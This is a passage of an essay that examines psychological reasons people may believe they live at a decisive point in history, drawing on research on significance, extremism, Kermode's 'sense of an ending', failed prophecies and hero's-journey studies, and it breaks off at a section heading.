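Some invented numbers, purely for illustration, show how large the reward can be. Suppose 10,000 people are trying to prevent a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive. The disaster could be a pandemic, a nuclear war or, for AI risk workers, a takeover by AI systems. Together they reduce its probability by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. The expected number of lives saved is the reduction in probability multiplied by the number of people at risk, and dividing it equally gives each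 worker's share:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 8,000 lives

"Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes. There is a 99% chance that the group's work doesn't affect whether the disaster happens, and a 1% chance that it saves everybody. The 8,000 is also an average over the workers. Someone who joins after the others have taken the most useful jobs may add far less.

If the premises are right, this sum is a sound reason to do the work. It should persuade anyone who cares about the lives of strangers, even if they have no interest in respect or importance. But the sum also makes the premises very rewarding to believe, since very few careers let someone think they are saving as many people as live in a small town.

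The value of the work depends on how much it reduces the risk, but the feeling of significance depends on how much the worker and their colleagues think it does. If the true reduction were a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, each person's share would fall from 8,000 lives to 0.8. Nobody can measure which figure is right for a disaster that has never happened. Motivated reasoning works best in such conditions, because a person can go from believing the lower figure to believing the higher one without meeting any fact that contradicts them.

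The calculation can also come out negative. If the group's efforts accidentally raised the risk by one percentage point, each member would account for 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who mainly wanted to save lives would worry a good deal about this. They would also be delighted to learn that the danger was much smaller than they thought, or that someone else had already dealt with it. Someone who mainly wanted to matter would find that bad news. Most people probably have both motives and would feel relieved and slightly disappointed.

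### Do important causes make people feel important?

Research on activists gives some support to the idea that a more important cause provides more significance. Kruglanski and colleagues describe six studies whose participants included labour, feminist and environmental activists. People who thought their cause more important were more willing to act for it, and the personal significance they gained from taking part partly explained this link. One study compared two groups of Polish environmentalists trying to stop the government from logging a forest. Some camped in the forest and chained themselves to the machines, while others demonstrated or gave money. Those who took the extreme action reported more pride and a greater sense of meaning.

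The campers might have felt this way because the action was more significant, or because people who have spent nights in a cold forest need to believe it was worthwhile. An experiment described in PsyPost's *Radical leaders inspire stronger devotion because they make followers feel significant* gives better evidence of cause and effect. When the researchers portrayed a political party as more radical, its supporters thought its goals were more important, felt more significant and said they were more willing to make sacrifices. But they were no more likely to actually take on a task that would help the party.

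Many supporters who had read that their party was moderate later remembered reading that it was radical. The researchers suggest that people resist the word "moderate" when it would make their commitment seem less worthwhile, though careless reading could explain some of the mistakes.

In the other results, people believe a cause matters a great deal, so they feel that they matter by serving it. For the need to matter to produce the climax belief, people who want significance must also come to overestimate how much is at stake. *The Quest for Significance Motivates Self-Sacrifice* provides partial evidence for this. In one of its experiments, people who had failed at something important became more willing to sacrifice themselves for a cause than people who had failed at something trivial. But the experiment measured willingness to sacrifice, and a person can become more devoted to a cause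 without changing their mind about how important it is.

### What the research on extremism found

Most studies of the theory concern violent extremism. *Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 42 of them. It separates the need for significance, roughly the feeling of having too little of it, from the quest for significance, the effort to get more. The quest had a strong association with violent extremism, narrative and network had moderate associations, and the need had a weak one. The results varied with how researchers had measured or manipulated these factors, but not with the kind of people they had studied.

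In *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a related team, Da Silva, Amadio and colleagues (2024), reviewed 84 studies and reported that researchers had measured all the elements of the theory in very different ways. Seventy-four findings agreed with the theory's predictions and 29 did not. This count weights small and large studies equally, so it is only a rough guide to how well the evidence supports the theory.

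*The significance quest theory and the 3N model* found inconsistent evidence on whether people who had lost significance were more likely to hold an extremist narrative. The evidence linking a loss of significance to belonging to an extremist network was more consistent. If this difference holds up, people who feel insignificant may first look for a group and pick up its beliefs afterwards.

A survey in *From relatedness frustrated to violent extremism* (Waterschoot, Waterschoot and Roets, 2025) supports this. The researchers considered significance too hard to measure directly, so they asked about three needs that might contribute to it: closeness to other people, competence, and control over one's own life. People who lacked close relationships were more likely to have violent extremist attitudes, and the other two needs explained relatively little more of the difference in attitudes. Some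 of what looks like a wish to matter in history could be loneliness.

In *Social context moderates the effects of quest for significance on violent extremism*, Jasko, Webber and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at the network by comparing people in more and less radical surroundings. They carried out four surveys in Sri Lanka, Morocco and Indonesia, with 260 to 379 people in each. In Sri Lanka, for example, they compared former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army defeated in 2009, with Tamils from the same communities who had never belonged to it. Across the four studies, feeling that one's group lacked the recognition it deserved was more strongly linked to support for political violence in the more radical settings.

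The Sri Lankan results are more mixed than this summary suggests. Among people who had never joined the Tigers, those who felt most strongly that Tamils lacked recognition supported violence less. Former members showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction, just short of statistical significance. They also supported violence less overall, perhaps because they had been through government rehabilitation. Feelings of personal worthlessness were more strongly linked to support for violence among people who had never joined than among former members.

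A further difficulty is that the researchers measured the quest for collective significance with statements such as "I will never be satisfied until Tamils get the recognition they deserve". Agreeing with this expresses a need, but also something close to a political demand, so it isn't surprising that people who agreed also tended to want a separate Tamil state. This overlap may help explain why studies find stronger results for the quest than for the need.

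The largest synthesis, *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2025), covers 75 samples and 30,082 people. It includes needs for belonging, self-esteem, respect and self-fulfilment. The overall correlation between these needs and extremism was 0.02, not significantly different from zero.

That average combines two kinds of measure that gave very different results. Some studies asked whether people's needs were satisfied, for instance whether they felt like outsiders. The correlation there was −0.09, so people whose needs were better satisfied were slightly less extreme. Other studies asked how strongly people desired something, such as acceptance by others. The correlation there was 0.21, so people with stronger desires were more extreme. Both results agree with the theory, but they largely cancel out in the average because they have opposite signs.

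Neither correlation is large. With a correlation of 0.21, someone whose desire is above the median has about a 57% chance of being above the median in extremism, where 50% would mean no link. For unsatisfied needs, the chance is about 53%. For the need for respect, which is closest to the need for significance, Wood and Hales found a correlation of 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. This figure again mixes the two kinds of measure, so it probably understates the link. The results also differed by ideology, with a correlation of 0.19 for Islamist extremism and −0.21 for the far left, which is hard to explain if the same need lies behind every kind of extremism.

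Most of this research is correlational, so the order of events is unclear. People might join an extreme movement because they want respect, or they might want respect more after joining because outsiders now avoid them. The choice of sample can also limit what a study explains. In *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski studied 1,496 people who had committed ideological crimes in the United States and found that economic and social losses each predicted the use of violence. Since everyone in the sample had already broken the law for an ideology, the study can help explain why some of them became violent but not why they accepted the ideology.

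Supporting violence is also very different from thinking that one lives at a turning point in history. Violence is risky and most people disapprove of it, so it may take an unusually strong need to push someone towards it, whereas believing that the present is decisive carries little risk. The need to matter might therefore influence this belief more easily than it influences violence, or its effect on the belief might be too small to notice. We can't tell which from the research on extremism.

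### Mattering and a meaningful life

Research on ordinary people, most of whom will never join a radical movement, gives better evidence that people value mattering. Psychologists often divide the sense that life is meaningful into three parts. Coherence is the feeling that one's experiences make sense, purpose is having aims to work towards, and mattering is the feeling that one's life makes a difference. In *Meaning Is About Mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) asked which of these leads people to judge their lives meaningful.

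The researchers surveyed 168 students twice, a month apart, then repeated the study with 442 adults recruited online, of whom 326 completed both surveys. They published their predictions before the second study. In both studies, people who felt more strongly at the start that they mattered found their lives more meaningful a month later, after accounting for how meaningful they had found their lives at the start. People who scored one standard deviation higher in mattering later scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in meaning. Once the analysis included mattering, coherence and purpose did not reliably predict later meaning. Mattering predicted meaning among both religious and non-religious participants.

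The researchers measured mattering with statements such as "my existence matters even in the grand scheme of the universe" (as adapted in Baylor University's *Self Reflection Worksheet Meaning in Life*, 2024). Few people can point to anything in their daily lives that would justify agreeing. A religious person can say that God made them for a reason, and a secular person who believes the climax claim can say that the future of life on Earth depends partly on what they do. The climax claim should be especially valuable to secular people, who have fewer other reasons to agree.

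Costin and Vignoles later predicted, in *What do people find most meaningful?* (2023), that beliefs and identities make life meaningful to the extent that they provide coherence, purpose and mattering. The belief that one lives at the climax of history could provide all three, since it explains the news, supplies a goal and makes the believer's work important.

But people have much easier ways to feel that they matter. Guthrie, Maffly-Kipp and colleagues (2024), in *Interpersonal mattering and the experience of meaning in life*, found that mattering to other people contributes to a sense of meaning at least as much as mattering to the universe. In one study, they made participants feel more important to others, and the participants then rated their lives as more meaningful. A parent or a good friend already matters in this way, whatever happens to the human race. So people can satisfy the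 need to matter, like the wish for symbolic immortality, without living in a decisive age. We expect the climax belief to appeal most to people who get little sense of importance from those around them, or whose friends admire only work on the largest problems. Researchers could test this by asking people how much they matter to others before they encounter a movement that holds this belief, then tracking who joins.

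### Good causes and bad ones

Significance quest theory is hard to disprove because it is so broad. Almost everyone has suffered a failure, feared a humiliation or seen a chance to impress people, so a psychologist looking back over a believer's life will nearly always find something that could have aroused the need to matter. The theory is easier to test when researchers measure the need beforehand or create it in an experiment, and those studies have produced weaker and less consistent results than the life stories suggest.

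The theory is also broad enough to apply to causes of every kind. According to the theory, the Dutch participants who offered to help refugees after a frustration were restoring their significance, and so was a 20-year-old Iraqi militant who hoped for an important mission and told *TIME* magazine in 2005 that the day he made the list of suicide bombers was the happiest of his life. Kruglanski and colleagues point out that two narratives can meet the same psychological need without being morally equal.

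The theory also can't be used to judge whether a belief is accurate. A doctor who joined the campaign to eradicate smallpox may have wanted admiration and a place in history, but the disease was killing people whatever her motives. Nothing in the theory distinguishes her from someone who devoted the same years to a danger that didn't exist. Both would have felt the need to matter, learned a narrative and enjoyed the respect of their colleagues. We would have to examine the evidence for each danger to find out which of them was right.

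## Why a story needs an ending

People may also want the present to make sense, whether or not they survive it or matter in it. A reader who wonders why a stranger turned up in chapter two of a novel can read on and find out. Nobody can do this with history, because everyone dies partway through. In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), the British literary critic Frank Kermode argued that people make up for this by imagining an end, usually a near one.

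Kermode's book began as a series of lectures at Bryn Mawr College in 1965, three years after the Cuban missile crisis. Its main subject was fiction, which for Kermode included religious and political ideas as well as novels. Emergence Magazine's *Beginning with the End* describes the wish he had in mind as wanting to believe that time has a shape, as a life does, and that we occupy a privileged place in it.

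### Living in the middle

Kermode took the phrase "in the middest" from the Elizabethan poet Philip Sidney. People are born into the middle of things, long after the world began, and die there too, before they learn how it turns out. From the middle, they see only one event after another. A war breaks out, a government falls, someone invents a machine, and it isn't clear which of these is important or what any of them is leading to.

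An ending would show what earlier events meant. Once readers know that the doctor was the murderer, they can see that an earlier remark about his gloves was a clue. In the same way, people who are sure how history ends can pick out the events that lead there. Open Letters Monthly's *Seer Blest* describes this as projecting meaning backwards from the ending onto everything before it.

No one has reached the end of history, so people have to imagine it, and each generation has a reason to imagine that it is close. If the world had another 100,000 years to run, the present would still be somewhere in the middle, and most of today's news would have nothing to do with how the story ends. With only twenty years left, almost any event could be a clue to the ending.

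Kermode's best-known example is a ticking clock. The clock makes much the same sound each time, but people hear "tick-tock", inventing a difference that makes one sound a beginning and the next an end. He called this a model of a plot. Between tick and tock the listener is waiting for something, so the interval has a shape, while the interval between tock and the next tick is just a gap. He cited experiments on rhythm in which listeners could accurately reproduce the intervals within a group of sounds but not the interval between groups, even when it never varied. A novelist has to keep readers expecting the ending for hundreds of pages.

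He also borrowed two Greek words from theologians. *Chronos* is time that merely passes, and *kairos* is a moment that is significant because of its relation to the end. The last five minutes of a level football match are as long as any other five, but the crowd watches them differently because the result depends on them. Someone who believes that history is nearly over can feel this way about an ordinary week at work, even if they feel no more important than a spectator.

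### From a date to a permanent crisis

When people set a date for the end of the world, it usually passes without incident. Kermode noticed that people rarely stop believing in an apocalypse as a result, and wrote that it "can be disconfirmed without being discredited".

Kermode's main example is Christianity. The first Christians expected the world to end soon. When it didn't, the church put more weight on the sacraments and on each person's own death, and theologians increasingly treated the end as something present at every moment. Kermode sees this change beginning in St Paul and St John. John puns on the Greek word *krisis*, which means both judgement and separation and is the source of our "crisis".

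Followers of the medieval abbot Joachim of Fiore believed in a period of transition before the last age of history. Kermode thought modern people had kept the transition but made it an age of its own, so that they live in permanent transition and therefore permanent crisis. He saw a similar change in *King Lear*. Everything in the play points towards a final catastrophe, but each time the worst seems to have happened, something worse follows, and at the end the exhausted survivors have to carry on.

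A claim that we live in permanent crisis is much harder to refute than a prediction with a date. *Kermode on our endless epoch of transition* (2018), a blog post, quotes Kermode's remark that "crisis is a way of thinking about one's moment" and isn't inherent in the moment. The blogger adds that some crises are real, as hindsight shows, but suspects that people in every period tell themselves things have changed a lot. If Kermode is right, people will feel they are living through a crisis in safe decades as well as dangerous ones, so the feeling won't help them tell which kind they are in.

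Kermode was content for people to imagine ends as long as they remembered that they had imagined them. People who know that a story is a fiction give it what he called conditional assent. They use it to find things out and change it when it stops helping. He called a story a myth when people take it as fact and give it absolute assent. Fictions can decay into myths, and he gave anti-Semitism as an example of one that had and *King Lear* as an example of one that hadn't.

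This distinction fits some believers better than others. A follower of William Miller in 1844 took the date as fact. But a scientist who thinks there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe this century is making a forecast, which may or may not be accurate. She isn't using a story she knows to be invented or giving absolute assent. People can enjoy inventing endings, but that doesn't mean every ending is invented.

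Most of Kermode's evidence comes from poets, novelists and theologians, who may not be typical. In the novelist Ian McEwan's summary of the book, quoted in The American Conservative, the feeling of living at the end of times is very common, "especially" among artists. Some ancient philosophers did not believe in a final end. Aristotle thought that people had discovered everything worth knowing countless times before, and many Stoics expected the world to burn and begin again for ever. Each cycle had an ending, but no generation could think of its own as the last.

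The feeling also seems to have been stronger at some times than at others. According to Palladium's 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, there was almost no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation before 1914, even though trains, mass production and electric light had already changed daily life. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After the First World War, the fear of technology destroying civilisation suddenly became widespread.

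At first people feared some unknown weapon at an unknown date. After 1945 more of them expected a particular technology to destroy civilisation within their own lifetimes, beginning with the nuclear bomb. Fears about overpopulation, pollution and global warming followed, and now AI. The Palladium essay isn't a systematic count, and a 1908 novel by H. G. Wells had already described an air war that brings down civilisation. But if the chronology is roughly right, the belief required both a wish for an ending and something frightening to attach it to. The essay adds that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the pattern.

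### A lifetime and the world's time

The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg thought people want the end to be near because they resent the idea of the world going on without them. His *Lebenszeit und Weltzeit* ("Lifetime and World Time", 1986) starts from the fact that one life is too short to experience what we call the world. Science widened the gap between the two by showing that the universe is far older than people had supposed and likely to last far longer. Blumenberg called this widening the opening of the "time scissors".

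Goebel's (2001) essay on Blumenberg's criticism of apocalyptic thinking, *Die Apokalypse der Vernunft*, explains why this gap upsets people. The world didn't begin when we were born and won't end when we die. It would be the same if we had never lived, and it will soon be as though we hadn't. Blumenberg thought people respond by wishing that their lifetime and the world's time would coincide, so that the world would end when they do.

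He believed that scholars had overlooked this attraction of early Christianity because they concentrated on its promise of salvation. He wrote that a preacher needed very little eloquence to set whole peoples in motion if he could persuade them that those now alive would experience everything there was to experience. *Ende* (Weidner, 2014) quotes a note from Blumenberg's papers saying that there is always a "need for the end of the world" among people who can't cope with their lives or think they can't.

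Blumenberg's most extreme example is Hitler. Blumenberg quotes him as saying that fate had commanded him to complete everything within one short human life, and as threatening that if the Germans went under, they would take a world with them. Blumenberg read this as a deluded attempt to shrink the world's time by force to the length of one man's life.

Some people might want the world to end with them because they resent the thought of others enjoying it after they die. Others might only want to be there for the most important thing that ever happens, and a great transformation would satisfy them as well as a catastrophe.

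The resentful wish seems uncommon. Very few of the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' study welcomed human extinction, and Scheffler's thought experiments suggest that people rely on others living after them. The wish to be present at the climax is more believable, but the evidence for it isn't strong either. People with this wish would want the climax to come before they died, so they would have to keep moving the expected date closer as they aged. The share of people who expect the end within their lifetime should then stay fairly level with age, but in Billet and colleagues' survey, belief mostly declined with age. This counts mildly against the idea, though the survey compared people of different ages at one time rather than following them as they aged.

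Blumenberg advised people to stop pressing ultimate questions and make do with the lives they have. According to Goebel, Blumenberg also thought humanity was "ridiculously far" from being able to exterminate itself, and could at most decimate itself. Whether he was right depends on weapons, diseases and the climate, not on why people are attracted to the idea of the end.

### Can people recognise a historic moment?

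Kermode assumed that people in the middle of history can't tell what events mean until they have an ending. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the American philosopher Arthur Danto defended the very similar view that judgements of historical significance generally depend on later events. For example, nobody in 1618 could have said that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody knew it would last thirty years.

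He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse it perfectly. Even this chronicler couldn't say how future historians will rank today's events, because their judgement will depend on things that haven't happened yet. In July 1789, the chronicler couldn't have known what the storming of the Bastille would come to mean without foreseeing the French Revolution and how it changed ideas about who holds power.

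*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested this using 1,952,029 cables from the US State Department and its embassies, sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. This let the researchers compare what had seemed important at the time with what historians later selected.

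The researchers measured how important a cable had seemed by how officials had handled it, for instance whether the officials had classified it as secret or marked it for the president's attention. They also built a computer model to stand in for Danto's chronicler. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978, using both the text of the cables and the officials' markings. They then used both methods to look for the 168 historic cables among the more than 320,000 from 1979.

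| Method | Cables picked as historic | Picks the historians also chose | Picks the historians left out | Historic cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' markings | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Computer model | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

About 98% of the cables picked using the officials' markings were false alarms. The model produced far fewer, with 173, and some of those may not have been real mistakes. 83 of the 173 dealt with the same subjects as cables the historians had chosen, and the historians may have wanted only one or two examples of each subject.

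The cables that the model missed are harder to explain away. The model gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about a review of a policy against hiring gay people. Officials treated the cable as routine administration and didn't classify it, but scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but their figures also show that people can recognise historic events far better than chance. A 1979 cable chosen at random had about a one in 1,900 chance of entering the official record. For a cable picked out by the officials' markings, the chance was about one in 45, roughly 40 times better. Of the ten cables with the highest importance scores across the whole period, eight concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. But unimportant events are so numerous that most of the events people call historic turn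 out not to be.

The study is a limited test of the climax belief. The researchers inferred officials' views from how the officials labelled their messages, and later work may revise the judgments of historians writing only a few decades after the events. Someone who thinks this century is decisive is also comparing it with other centuries, which is a different task from sorting one year's cables.

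People can also know that a great deal is at stake without knowing what historians will say. In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers could see that a mistake over Cuba might kill millions of people. Danto's argument doesn't count against this knowledge, but it is a problem for anyone who says that no later period will matter as much as this one, because they would have to know what happens later. Human extinction would be an exception, since no later human action could change how much the present mattered. But anyone who calls the present decisive for that reason would have to know already that extinction is coming.

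### People who don't live in stories

Kermode wrote as though everyone wants time to have a shape. In *Against Narrativity*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson (2004) rejects two claims that many psychologists and philosophers accept: that people naturally experience their lives as stories, and that they need to do so to live well.

Strawson distinguishes two ways of experiencing oneself over time. A Diachronic person feels that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. An Episodic person doesn't feel this, though they know they are the same human being. Strawson says he is fairly Episodic himself. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush towards him, but it doesn't feel like something that happened to the self he is now. He has no sense of his life as a story and no great interest in his past. He thinks Montaigne,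 Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan were or are Episodic too. He also suspects that people who want to give their whole life an ethical shape are moved by a sense of their own importance, a motive that looks more like the need to matter than a need for endings.

*Spectator to One's Own Life*, a reply to Strawson, objects that his case rests on his report of his own experience, and argues that a truly Episodic life would probably be fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Lukić (2024) thinks Strawson has shown a limit to the idea that people need a life story, but hasn't offered a good alternative, because very few people can do without such a story.

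Even a few Episodic people would show that the need for a story isn't universal, whether or not their lives are good. They might still wonder where history is going, since someone with little interest in their own past can be fascinated by Rome's. But Kermode's explanation starts from the wish to connect one's own short life with a beginning and an end, and Episodic people should feel this wish less strongly. If he is right, they should also be less likely to think that they live at the climax of history. A survey could test this by measuring how Episodic people are and whether they hold this belief. It would also need to measure whether they see themselves as the hero of the story, which is a separate attraction of the belief.

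### When the date passes

If people hold a belief because they need an ending, we might expect them to keep it when the ending fails to arrive. The most famous evidence that they do is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed aliens were sending her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, pretended to believe, and waited with the others.

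No saucers came, and early on the morning of the 21st Martin received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had shown little interest in recruiting now took their story to the press and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with what they know or have done, and try to reduce the conflict. A believer who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could do this by persuading others to believe it.

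Thomas Kelly (2025), an independent scholar, argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. He worked from Festinger's own papers, which Bunk reports became available at the University of Michigan in early 2025.

He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers. Festinger and his co-authors wrote that apparently none had printed his announcement, but a magazine did that September. Martin was trying to win over local high-school students, and the group was planning a book.

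Kelly also compares how the psychologists describe two visits. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists treated this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the aliens had failed to appear at an appointed time, Martin spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. The psychologists cited this visit as an example of how hard the group was working to win converts.

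Riecken's own behaviour is harder to excuse. The group called him Brother Henry and thought he had a special spiritual role, a belief he encouraged. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he had doubts and asked for help. "I can't afford to doubt," Laughead told him. "I have to believe". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message about the flood.

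Laughead sounds like a man who had given up too much to change his mind. But he was comforting Riecken, a psychologist who was only pretending to lose his faith, so nobody can know what he would have said if Riecken had not been there. According to Kelly, Martin later recanted and the group broke up. A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the paper, points out that if Kelly is right, the psychologists fit their own theory better than the cult did, because their prediction failed and they set out to persuade everyone that it had come true.

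Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly. A Pentecostal group whose apocalypse didn't happen in the early 1960s made no new effort to win converts, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after its own prediction failed. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that they recruited less after a prophecy failed. Some well-known reviews had concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly argues that survivors are easier to study than groups that have disappeared. Of the five groups that one review gave as examples of survival, two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost a large part of its membership, and nobody can establish what happened to another.

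This evidence makes it doubtful that a failed prediction usually strengthens belief. It also suggests that the wish for an ending isn't strong enough to keep most people believing after an obvious disappointment. It doesn't refute cognitive dissonance in general, which psychologists have also studied in laboratories.

Kermode's point about disconfirmed prophecies can still be right, because he was describing how ideas survive, and an idea can survive after most of its believers abandon it. Many of William Miller's followers gave up after October 1844. Others decided that the date was correct but the event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group.

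According to Goebel, Blumenberg thought that early Christian theologians had done something similar by moving the decisive event into the past, with Christ, so that only its completion lay ahead and no passing date could prove them wrong. Weidner notes that biblical scholars have found little support in the sources for the crisis that supposedly forced this change. But a belief with a vague or movable date does escape the test that Martin's group failed, and so may predictions about AI when people postpone their deadlines.

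### Endings that leave nobody to understand them

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan thinks Kermode's kind of ending is very different from human extinction. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), he says people have only begun to grasp the possibility of extinction in the last couple of centuries. Earlier Europeans could imagine the destruction of the Earth, but they generally assumed the universe guaranteed that goodness and reason would survive. Some thought that if humans died out here, they would live on or reappear on another planet.

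Moynihan calls apocalypse and extinction "false friends", like the English word "gift" and the German *Gift*, which means poison. Playing on Kermode's title, he says that apocalypse provides "a sense of an ending" and extinction "the ending of sense". An apocalypse completes the story, because God judges the living and the dead, the good receive their reward, and everyone finds out what history was for. After extinction, the stars keep burning for billions of years with nobody there to find meaning in any of it.

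This suggests that the need for an ending should draw people towards a last judgement or a utopia and give them little reason to believe in extinction. Moynihan goes further and says that modern ideas about existential risk have nothing to do with religious ideas of apocalypse. The two certainly make different claims, but that doesn't show that they differ in their emotional appeal, because an imagined ending affects people who are still alive. Someone who expects humanity to die out in thirty years can use that expectation to make sense of the news today, even though nobody will be left to make sense of anything afterwards.

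People can also give extinction a moral. A species that grows too clever and destroys itself with its own inventions makes a good tragedy, with a flaw, a warning and a punishment. Palladium describes a related reaction to nuclear war, in which it seems almost offensive to suggest that the war might kill a hundred million people and then become one more chapter in the history books while the survivors rebuild.

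An asteroid that nobody saw coming could kill everyone, as a human-made disaster could, but it would make a poor story. So if the story is part of the attraction, people should overestimate the danger of human-made disasters relative to natural ones. To test this, researchers would need to compare people's answers with good estimates of each danger. Showing that people worry more about human-made disasters wouldn't be enough, since those may really be more likely.

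## Seeing oneself as the hero

People who think history is reaching its climax can also give themselves a part in it. The appeal of being a hero differs slightly from the need to matter, because a hero has to struggle and change as well as do something important. Someone who pays for ten thousand malaria nets matters a great deal, but making a bank transfer involves little of the struggle or change expected of a hero.

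Psychologists use the term narrative identity for the story a person tells about their own life to give it unity and purpose. Dan McAdams, a psychologist at Northwestern University, helped develop the idea in the 1980s. He had been teaching Erik Erikson's theory that young adults have to work out who they are, and he came to think that "if you could see an identity, it would be a story" (Nautilus, *We Can Be Heroes*, 2023). A person's life story includes an imagined future as well as a past, so their expectations about the world can become part of it.

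McAdams has spent decades collecting the life stories of middle-aged adults. Those most committed to helping younger generations often told redemption stories, in which something bad leads to something good. The unhappiest people more often told contamination stories, in which something good suddenly goes bad and nobody can undo it. This doesn't show that redemption stories make people happy, because people whose lives have gone well have more good endings to describe.

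Culture also influences how people tell these stories. *Narrating the Dark Night of the Soul* examines 426 stories that 158 American adults told about the lowest points in their lives. It describes a four-step script in which the teller explains the situation, expresses emotion, reaches some closure and finds a positive meaning in what happened.

### The hero's journey in seven parts

The best-known script for a heroic life comes from the mythologist Joseph Campbell, who argued in *The Hero with a Thousand Faces* (1949) that myths from many cultures share a plot in which a hero leaves home, overcomes trials and returns transformed. Campbell divided this "hero's journey" into 17 steps, some of which, such as befriending a goddess, don't fit ordinary lives.

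*Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (Rogers, Chicas and colleagues, including McAdams, 2023) reduced the journey's steps to seven elements that could appear in an ordinary life: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances that starts the journey, a quest, allies, a challenge, a personal transformation and a legacy.

The researchers wrote a 21-item questionnaire, the Hero's Journey Scale, with statements such as "My life has a clear objective" and "I will have a lasting impact on others". In their first study, they gave it to 592 Americans chosen to match the country in age, sex and ethnicity. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher on meaning in life.

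This relationship is very strong, but the two questionnaires overlap. The researchers measured meaning with Costin and Vignoles's questions, which ask whether people have goals and whether their lives matter. Someone who says their life has a clear objective will naturally also say they have goals. When the researchers took account of nine related traits, such as grit and autonomy, the relationship fell from 0.74 to 0.42.

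The next two studies relied less on what people said about themselves. In the second study, 414 people recorded their life stories, usually in about three minutes, and trained coders rated how far each of the seven elements was present. Each extra point on the coders' five-point scale was associated with a score 0.43 points higher on a meaning questionnaire. In the third study, coders rated two-to-three-hour interviews with 60 people in their mid-fifties from the Chicago area. Those whose stories had more of the elements scored higher on flourishing, even after the researchers accounted for redemption. But the coders often disagreed, and the measure of flourishing included concern for future generations, which is close to the legacy element.

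### Retelling a life

Rogers and colleagues designed a writing exercise to test whether a heroic story makes life feel more meaningful. Participants described what had set them on their path, what they were aiming for, what stood in their way, who helped them, how they grew and what legacy they had left. They then explained how they might see themselves as a hero on an epic journey. A comparison group wrote about neutral features of their lives, such as objects in their homes.

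The fourth study, with 240 participants, checked that the exercise changed how people saw their lives. Those who did it scored 0.57 standard deviations higher on the Hero's Journey Scale. This was to be expected, since they had just explained how they were heroes and one of the scale's statements was "I am a hero on a journey". Coders who read the life stories that participants wrote afterwards found a smaller difference, of 0.29 standard deviations.

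The fifth study measured meaning in life among 381 participants. The group that did the exercise averaged 5.14 and the comparison group 4.83, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The average person who retold their life therefore scored higher than about 59% of the comparison group. People gained about as much whether or not they had found their lives meaningful the day before.

In the sixth study, each of 449 people did the whole exercise, one of two partial versions, or the neutral task. One partial version asked about the seven elements in random order and never mentioned heroes. The other asked people to describe eight episodes in which they were an "epic hero".

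| What participants wrote about | Average meaning in life |
|---|---|
| The whole hero's journey | 5.73 |
| Episodes as an epic hero | 5.49 |
| The seven elements, in random order | 5.46 |
| Neutral features of their lives | 5.20 |

The researchers conclude that people benefit most from combining the elements into one heroic story. The full exercise did have the best average results, but they weren't significantly better than those of either partial version. Remembering one's friends and goals may do about as much good as thinking of oneself as a hero.

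The seventh study is the most relevant to the climax belief because it tested whether a heroic story changes how people interpret other things. After the writing task, 275 participants copied strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They then picked, from 30 new strings, the ones they thought followed the same rules, as half of them did. People who had retold their lives picked 12.33 strings on average, against 11.07 in the comparison group, but were no more accurate. The reported averages imply that about 0.7 of the 1.26 extra picks were right and 0.6 were wrong, close to what guessing would produce.

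If the same thing happened when people read the news, someone who saw themselves as a hero might find more signs of a coming crisis without getting better at recognising real ones. But judging letter strings is very different from judging history. The result is also less secure than it looks, because the statistical test Rogers and colleagues used assumes that the number of picks varies much less from person to person than it did here. An ordinary comparison of the two averages, assuming groups of equal size, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

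In the eighth study, in the summer of 2020, 267 people described their most important personal problem and did one of the writing tasks the next day. Those who retold their lives took a more positive view of the problem (by 0.26 standard deviations) and reported coping better with it (by 0.41). Everyone also wrote down their plans for the next month, and coders who rated the quality of these plans found no significant difference between the groups.

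All participants in these studies were American, and nobody knows how long the effects last. The researchers also warn that casting oneself as a righteous hero might encourage narcissism or "a commitment to misguided causes".

### A part already written

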